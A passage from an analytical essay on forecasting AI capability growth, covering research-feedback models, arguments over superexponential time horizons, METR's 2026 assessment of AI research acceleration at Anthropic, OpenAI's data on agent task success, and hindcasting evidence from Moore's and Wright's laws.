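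This steady decline depends on an odd assumption in the simplified formula, that every method contributes its full growth rate long before its inflection point. Reasoning would then have been raising capability at full speed years before anyone trained a reasoning model. The model that Ge and colleagues fit to data avoids this by multiplying base capability by 1 + γ·(reasoning), which equals 1 for models without reasoning. If every factor has the form 1 + γσ, each new method multiplies capability by up to 1 + γ around the time it arrives, and capability then stays at the higher level. If a new method arrived every two years and each one quadrupled time horizons, horizons would double every year on average for as long as such methods kept arriving.

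Progress therefore plateaus only if new methods run out. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether that will happen.

History gives some reason to expect more new methods. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng. It didn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, all of which AI could do by 2025. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to remain limited to tasks for which programmers could write explicit rules, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. Erdil concludes that forecasters should expect more such abrupt gains over the next decade.

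Erdil also estimated the chance of one particular discovery, a set of learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find them, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. If each tenfold increase between the developers' total and evolution's limit is equally likely to bring the discovery, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives a chance of about 20 percent. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, and notes that developers could also make up for worse algorithms with more compute. If this is right, new methods also depend on growth in compute, and would come less often if that growth slowed.

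METR counts four things developers have already scaled up: pretraining, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute models use when answering. It thinks one or two more could sustain progress. Kokotajlo regards most supposed limits of current AI as discredited, but takes two seriously: AI needs far more examples to learn than people do, and it doesn't keep learning on the job. Developers' success in scaling up four things in under a decade makes a fifth plausible, but four are too few to show how regularly new methods arrive.

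### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does some of the work of AI research, better AI makes research faster, which produces still better AI sooner. This feedback could bend the trend upwards. Suppose capability now rises by s points a year, and research speed doubles with every further D points. With C measured from today's level,

dC/dt = s·2^(C/D)

The solution is C = −D·log₂(1 − t·s·ln 2/D), which reaches infinity after D/(s·ln 2) years. The first D points take half that time, the next D take a quarter, and so on. The table uses a starting pace, s, of 15 points a year.

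| Points needed to double research speed (D) | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 15 | 30 | 45 | Never |
| 60 | 16.5 | 36.8 | 63.5 | 5.8 years |
| 30 | 18.4 | 51.1 | – | 2.9 years |
| 15 | 25.6 | – | – | 1.4 years |

In the first year, feedback with D = 60 adds 1.5 points to the gain, less than the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score. By the third year, it adds 18.5 points.

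D refers to the speed of the whole research process. An assistant that lets engineers write code twice as fast doesn't double research speed if they spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

That waiting can limit the speed-up. A company with a million automated researchers would still have to divide the same chips among their experiments. Suppose D is 30, but research can go at most three times as fast as today. The pace then rises from 15 points a year to 45 over about 1.9 years and stays there. The trend bends upwards, then becomes a steeper straight line.

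Ideas can also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If every H points of progress double the research needed for each further point, the equation becomes

dC/dt = s·2^(C/D − C/H)

When D and H are both 30, the two effects cancel and capability keeps rising by 15 points a year. If D stays at 30 but H is 45, the pace doubles only every 90 points, and the formula reaches infinity after 8.7 years instead of 2.9. If H is 20, difficulty outweighs feedback and the pace halves every 60 points. The difference between D and H therefore determines whether feedback produces an explosion, a steady trend or a slowdown, and nobody has measured either quantity well.

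### Two models of research feedback

METR's simpler model has eight parameters, and it includes both limits. Research output is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α · K^ζ

where L is human labour, K is compute, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. That is twice as far when AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as far when it does 99 percent. But METR gives compute much more weight than labour. At the middle of its ranges, α is about 0.21, so making labour go 100 times as far multiplies research output by only about 2.6.

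Software efficiency S then rises at the rate R·S^(1−β), where R is research output and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1, so research output must rise by 23 to 100 percent each time efficiency doubles to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. Even with the most favourable value of every parameter, the extra automation from a doubling of efficiency raises research output by only about 18 percent. In this model, software feedback therefore can't sustain itself, and progress continues to depend on growth in compute and staff.

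The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times today's, and software efficiency has improved between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold. Over nine years, however, those efficiency gains average between 2.2-fold and 6-fold a year, compared with METR's starting rate of fivefold. In most of these simulations, then, the huge increase in research effort from automation roughly offsets rising difficulty and slower growth in other inputs, or falls somewhat short.

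METR chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research. The parameters are mostly educated guesses, and METR sees little chance of testing the model against past data, because AI did so little research before 2025. Even so, METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. A wall here means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no new AI model designs appear, and developers find nothing new worth scaling up.

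The 33-parameter AI Futures Model leaves more room for explosive AI progress because it treats "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, as a skill separate from coding. Faster coding matters less and less once a shortage of compute limits experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The AI Futures Project asked what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved, while compute and coding ability stayed fixed. With median parameters, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, so the feedback weakens. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. These percentages reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about the parameters, many of which they set by intuition. Growth in compute could keep progress accelerating even if better taste alone would not.

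Comparing the new model with an earlier version shows how much the limits matter. The *AI 2027* forecast, run with median parameters, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. A superhuman coder is an AI that outperforms the best engineers while working much faster and at lower cost. About two of the five years' delay come from including diminishing returns to research and expecting smaller speed-ups from early AI. Accounting for experiment compute adds about one year, slower growth in compute and staff adds another, and revised parameters add the last.

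Neither model includes AI that designs and builds chips or speeds up growth in the wider economy. Either development could loosen the limit on compute, so a trend that had settled into a straight line could bend upwards again.

### The argument that time horizons must grow superexponentially

There is also an argument that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially even if AI does no research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the research supplement to *AI 2027*, gave superexponential growth probabilities of 45 and 40 percent, about the same as they gave exponential growth. In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The table compares the two cases before any speed-up from research feedback.

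| Horizon at 80 percent success | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

METR's original time-horizon paper gives one reason for this choice. If an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80 percent, no task is too long for it and its 80 percent horizon is infinite. A horizon that is finite today and infinite on some future date must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

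The other reason is that some skills work for projects of any length. *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people complete long projects by planning, splitting the work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills might therefore need to learn less to go from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks than it did to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

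In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, criticised both AI 2027's accelerating curve and the reasons given for it. The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so an AI that began at one nanosecond would get there as soon as one that began at 15 minutes. titotal also doubted that long tasks get easier to learn, because AI relies on training examples and there are far fewer of them for year-long projects than for short ones. As long as success keeps falling with task length, the horizon stays finite, however capable the AI is.

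titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Moss later found the same problem with newer data.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. It admitted that a bug had moved the forecast nine months earlier and that its case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. In the time-horizon model, these and other corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But Lifland came to think superexponential growth was more than 45 percent likely.

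Lifland replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do. A less capable AI is at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast then depends on knowing where today's AI is on the curve.

The dispute over whether AI time horizons could become infinite is partly about the standard AI must meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human test-takers, instead of using a fixed success rate of 50 or 80 percent. Let x be the logarithm of task length, and suppose the log-odds of success are p − qx for the AI and P − Qx for people. The AI's 50 percent horizon is at x = p/q, which becomes infinite only if q falls to zero, so that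 longer tasks are no harder for the AI. The proposed horizon is where the two success curves cross, at x = (p − P)/(q − Q). If the AI is already better at short tasks, this horizon becomes infinite when q falls to Q, so that the AI's log-odds of success fall no faster with task length than people's.

On this human-relative measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. A hyperbola fitted the human-relative data far better than an exponential did, but the two fitted the 50 percent horizon almost equally well. Both results depend on a weak human baseline, since METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to persist with long tasks. The participants' fitted success rate is 22 percent on 16-hour tasks and about 3 percent on one-month tasks. The comparison also depends heavily on which early models the fit includes.

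So an AI could match people at every task length and still have a finite horizon on METR's published measure. Lifland replies by considering AI that is much better than people and would also get more time and compute for longer tasks. Its success rate might rise with task length, or level off somewhere above 80 percent. Lifland considers either more likely than an eventual drop below 80 percent, but doesn't rule out such a drop.

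Even if time horizons eventually become infinite, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then, so this tells us little about the next few years. Lifland guesses that growth becomes substantially faster than exponential once horizons reach somewhere between weeks and months. METR's published measurements stop well short of that, so the data that once seemed to support faster-than-exponential growth come from below the range where the argument for it is strongest.

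The assumed shape of time-horizon growth has a large effect on forecasts. METR reports that varying this assumption can move the AI Futures Model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, which is one reason METR left time horizons out of its own model. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching to exponential growth delays the date by five years, to 2034. If horizons also keep doubling about every four months, the date is 2030.

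Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, which implies very fast growth on such work. Horizons that long would fit the superexponential argument, but they could also reflect how well current training suits these tasks. METR's November measurements still showed exponential growth on tasks that a program can score.

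### Observations that could separate the explanations

These mechanisms predict different combinations of changes in capability and inputs.

| Explanation | Capability trend | Accompanying evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | ECI slope changes in proportion to growth in effective compute | Growth in chips, spending or software efficiency changes first |
| Rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base | Pace falls back after a few years | Reinforcement learning stops gaining share of training compute |
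| Successive S-curves | Gains from each method shrink before the next arrives | Extra compute buys less within one method |
| Research feedback | Pace keeps rising on several measures | Research speeds up by more than growth in staff and compute can explain |
| Superexponential horizons | Each doubling of the horizon takes fewer ECI points | ECI and spending can stay on their old trends |

The last row allows a fairly direct test. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that each doubling of the horizon needs 0.92 times as much effective compute as the one before. If the ECI is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, the ECI points needed per doubling should shrink by the same factor, from 5 to about 2.6 after eight doublings. With exponential horizons, they would stay near 5.

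Research feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, is hard to identify from capability scores because extra spending can also speed up progress. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how many researchers companies employ, how those researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. No single figure is reliable, since a company might hire fewer people for reasons other than automation. Chan and colleagues also warn that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and miss other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

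Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from direct measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, taken every six months, than from time horizons. Such measurements, like Anthropic's of the speed-up among its own staff, would show whether the feedback is strengthening, though researchers would still have to convert coding speed to research speed.

A new training method could at first look much like feedback from AI speeding up AI research, since both would make ECI scores rise faster without a matching rise in compute. The method's effect should fade as developers exhaust it, while the effect of feedback should keep growing. Telling them apart could take until the method stops producing gains, and reasoning training has not clearly reached that point after two years.

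## Evidence of acceleration from inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies doing it, in models they have not yet released. Anthropic's internal index has risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The rise in OpenAI's internal index has sped up only slightly, if at all. Data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest.

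### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanies it, included its score on the AECI, an index Anthropic calculates using Epoch AI's method with added internal benchmarks. AECI scores are therefore not interchangeable with public ECI scores. The scores of earlier Claude models had stayed close to a straight line. Anthropic's chart shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later.

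Anthropic estimated the change of pace by putting a break in the line at one earlier model or another.

| Break placed at | AECI points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratios differ so much because both depend on one model, Mythos Preview. The extra slope is the model's height above the old trend line divided by the time since the break. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 but only 61 days after Opus 4.6, so a jump of the same size implies a much greater acceleration if the break is placed at Opus 4.6. The estimated size of the jump varies less between the two fits. Mythos Preview is about 5 points above the old trend in one and about 9 in the other, equal to between four and seven months of progress at the old pace.

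Measurement error probably can't explain all of that, because the intervals for top models on the public ECI extend only about 3 points either way. Anthropic might have trained its models in ways that particularly suit its internal benchmarks, which would systematically inflate the AECI.

Catching up with rivals could explain more of Anthropic's acceleration. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that much of it came from starting behind the frontier. A company that is behind can adopt methods that already work elsewhere, so its progress can speed up even when the frontier's does not. In November 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the public index, about 4 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released the same week. Closing that gap would account for most of the smaller estimate of the jump, or about half of the larger one.

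Another possible explanation is an unusually large training run. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier of models, bigger than the Opus tier. Moving up a size gives a company a one-time gain, after which progress can return to its old pace. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had given them no significant help, but it did not publish the details.

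Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. This is only weak evidence for a one-off jump, because Opus 4.7 belonged to the smaller tier and Mythos Preview had existed too briefly to help much in building it. A level shift and a steeper slope would produce the same result in April 2026, so only results from later models could distinguish them.

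### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop a further speed-up.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, and its history of efficiency gains. METR also saw staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, and records crediting progress to particular employees. It interviewed about 15 people and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give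 it access to their models.

The main result is that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project hold this view, though some disagreement remains. METR had expected little acceleration because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on growth in compute. A large speed-up would therefore probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

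METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is strong evidence against attributing the whole acceleration to one giant training run, but it does not rule out other kinds of spending. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Those inputs can include staff, computing power for experiments, and the cost of running AI agents. If a company spends far more on AI assistants and its research speeds up, an economist can be right to credit the spending even if METR is also right to credit the AI.

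### Why unreleased models matter

Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them by METR's codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

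The table shows why those months matter by comparing a one-off jump of 7 points in April 2026 with a slope that became 1.9 times as steep in October 2025. Both cases assume an earlier pace of 15.5 points a year. The scores are illustrative, not METR's measurements.

| AECI points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 7.8 | 11.6 | 15.5 |
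| Old trend plus a 7-point jump | 14.7 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep | 14.7 | 22.1 | 29.5 |

The two explanations are indistinguishable in April. The scores they predict differ by 3.5 points by July, about the error in a single score, and by 7 points by October. If there was only a one-off jump, the average pace of progress since October 2025 would have fallen from 1.9 times the old pace in April to 1.45 times in October.

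Anthropic's estimates did not fall that way. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three models are too few to rule out a second jump over the summer, and two large jumps in six months would mean that the company was progressing faster, whatever curve an analyst fits to them.

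The comparison also depends on dating models consistently. Companies often finish training a model months before they release it. If analysts dated older models by release and the newest by the end of training, they would measure the recent gains over too short a period. With a two-month delay, 14 months of progress would seem to have taken 12, and the pace would look about 17 percent faster than it was.

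Public scores offer a partial check on METR's result. On Epoch AI's revised scale, Anthropic's score rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 152 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. It then reached 174 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, four days after METR's report, which is about 23 points a year. The second rate is 1.5 times the first, a ratio at the bottom of METR's interval. This ratio depends on one very strong final model, but it shows that Anthropic's speed-up also appears outside its own benchmarks.

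Catching up also explains less of Anthropic's gain by this point. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic gained about 14 points more in a year than it would have at the old pace, which is more than three times its gap to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By June, Anthropic had also taken the public lead with Fable 5, so it had no competitor left to catch on that measure.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

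According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that the number is very uncertain. The percentage applies to the speed-up, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace. If the true new pace were only 1.3, AI would account for 0.24 of the extra 0.3 at the same percentage.

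The share has also grown over time. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as mainly a human achievement. People still lead the research. METR's interviewees described AI mostly as an assistant, but they reported signs that it would soon make more contributions entirely on its own.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than the measured speed-up. In an informal poll in April, 130 Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and it is hard to imagine doing today's work without AI when the work itself has changed.

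In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the true labour speed-up from Mythos at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It also suggested that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

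Even with an accurate productivity figure, we would still need to estimate how much it speeds up research, and experts disagree widely about this. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast. In a July note on researcher productivity, METR (2026) guessed that a 3.5-fold gain would be enough to double the pace.

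If overall speed equals productivity raised to a fixed power, each estimate determines that power. The table applies the three resulting conversions to the 12-fold self-report. The last column applies them in reverse, starting from METR's result that AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 divided by 1.18).

| Source of the conversion | Speed-up if staff are 12 times as productive | Productivity gain needed for a speed-up of 1.6 |
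|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 13-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2.7 | 3.3-fold |
| METR | 4.0 | 2.4-fold |

The staff's answers agree almost exactly with METR's measurement under Anthropic's conversion between productivity and progress, but under METR's conversion, the staff overestimate their productivity about fivefold. The polls therefore can't confirm the 80 percent figure until someone measures how productivity turns into progress.

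The threshold of 2 also matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, treats a doubling of the pace as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the assessment is evidence that Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that information had been removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concludes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

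Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He shared many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to measure. Anthropic also promised its own report on its pace of progress.

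Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted material supports several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

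METR says its estimate might be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, factors other than AI helped Anthropic's research, and the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for that period would have been a fifth faster than Anthropic's, the same recent growth would be a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of 1.9. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again, more automation could add to the speed-up, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

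### A smaller change at OpenAI

OpenAI's version of the ECI shows frontier models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Even if the two scales match, OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher. That is much closer to the steady public trend than to Anthropic's near-doubling, although OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily.

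The public record can stay steady while one company speeds up, because it includes only the best model available at any time. A company that starts behind can improve quickly for months before it takes the lead and the record steepens. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose, which would happen even if neither company grew faster than before.

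OpenAI has published more about everyday research work than Anthropic has. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more compute by then.

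OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, reports how often agents finished tasks unaided. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents completed 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of requests to launch one and 25 percent of requests to write code for serving models to users.

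### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Naam argues that data like these disprove the popular charts of AI progress. Naam estimates that, at 80 percent success, AI can handle tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's internal work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, while benchmark trends imply horizons of several hours. The OpenAI estimate is generous because Naam first raised the company's success rates to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

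OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check using METR's success curve. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two groups of tasks, the success rates for those groups determine the whole curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

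The October figure at 80 percent agrees with Naam's. But it is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it, so small errors can change it substantially. Rounding in the published percentages could put the March value between 9 and 17 minutes and the October value between 12 and 21. These four numbers therefore support Naam's figure for the 80 percent horizon but can't establish how fast the horizon grew.

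The 50 percent horizon, which is easier to estimate, rose about 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled roughly every five months, or every four to six after allowing for rounding, which is close to the pace of METR's trend. Naam's claim of much slower growth therefore depends on the stricter standard of success, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Success on short real tasks may improve slowly because many failures come from missing context or broken tools, which a more capable model can't always overcome.

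### Reconciling the measurements

Most of the difference in level may come from whose working time the researchers use to measure task length. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points above GPT-5's score, GPT-6 Astra's public scores of 166 and later 169 imply a 50 percent horizon of 21 to 32 hours. That is 10 to 14 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's own work. An expert in the particular code can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, and a tenfold difference would make the two measures nearly agree. Even with that adjustment, the 33-fold gap that Naam finds at 80 percent success would still be at least threefold.

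Differences between companies explain much of the apparent disagreement about growth. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's index would rise by 9.6 points in seven months, enough for the horizon to double 1.9 times. OpenAI's data on real work imply about 1.4 doublings. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, the index would rise by 17 points over the same period and the horizon would double 3.4 times. Growth measured on real work at OpenAI is a little slower than growth on OpenAI's own index, and much slower than growth on Anthropic's, which covers different models.

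Changes in the tasks researchers give agents can make growth in success rates look slower or faster than it is. Suppose agents improve from 50 to 80 percent success on routine tasks and from 10 to 40 percent on hard ones. If researchers first assign nine routine tasks for every hard one, and later assign equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises only from 46 to 60 percent, even though agents improved by 30 points on both kinds. If researchers instead learn which requests agents handle well and stop making the others, the overall rate can rise even if agents don't improve. iXBT notes that OpenAI warns that changes in delegated tasks may have affected its figures.

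Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates also leave out the hardest parts of research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that more activity does not prove faster progress. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on pretraining the newer model said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So a company can double its pace on well-specified tasks while agents are still unreliable at much of its daily work.

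The most useful missing evidence would be task-by-task success rates from Anthropic, measured the same way as OpenAI's. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing that detailed, so outsiders can't yet test whether the company with the steepest index has also made the fastest gains in real work.

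## What other technologies show about the shape of progress

The best data series on AI cover less than a decade, which is too short to show how long steady trends usually last. Many other technologies have records going back several decades. Researchers have used these records to test forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, forecasting from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

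### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of annual data. The two best-known rules are

Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. In this general form, it means costs fall exponentially with time, regardless of what anyone does. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes, ties progress to production, so costs fall faster when an industry grows faster.

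Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse. Differences between technologies affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule did. One rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (expected range 0.4 to 11). The expected error was a factor of 2 after 11 years and about 5 after 21.

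The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. If x = A·e^(gt), then e^(−mt) is proportional to x^(−m/g), so Moore's law becomes Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper each year while total production doubles every three years. Its cost falls by 27 percent with each doubling of production, and both laws fit perfectly. Their predictions differ only when production growth changes. If production began doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 19 percent a year, while Moore's would still predict 10 percent. The database had too few cases like this to show which law predicts better. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

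AI forecasters have the same problem. Computing power has grown roughly exponentially, so a trend in time and a trend in computing power fit the past equally well. They will give different forecasts once growth in computing power slows.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error bars on such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

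y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n. The effect of a shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. When analysts fit a straight line instead, they treat an unusually expensive year as temporary and expect the cost to return to the line.

If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

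τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from misjudging the average pace. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error grows with the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, misjudging the pace adds more error than future shocks do.

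Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only five past changes, and the longest reached 20 years ahead. Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. After they allowed for this, the model described the errors well. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to the 16 years Farmer and Lafond tested. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make older data useless.

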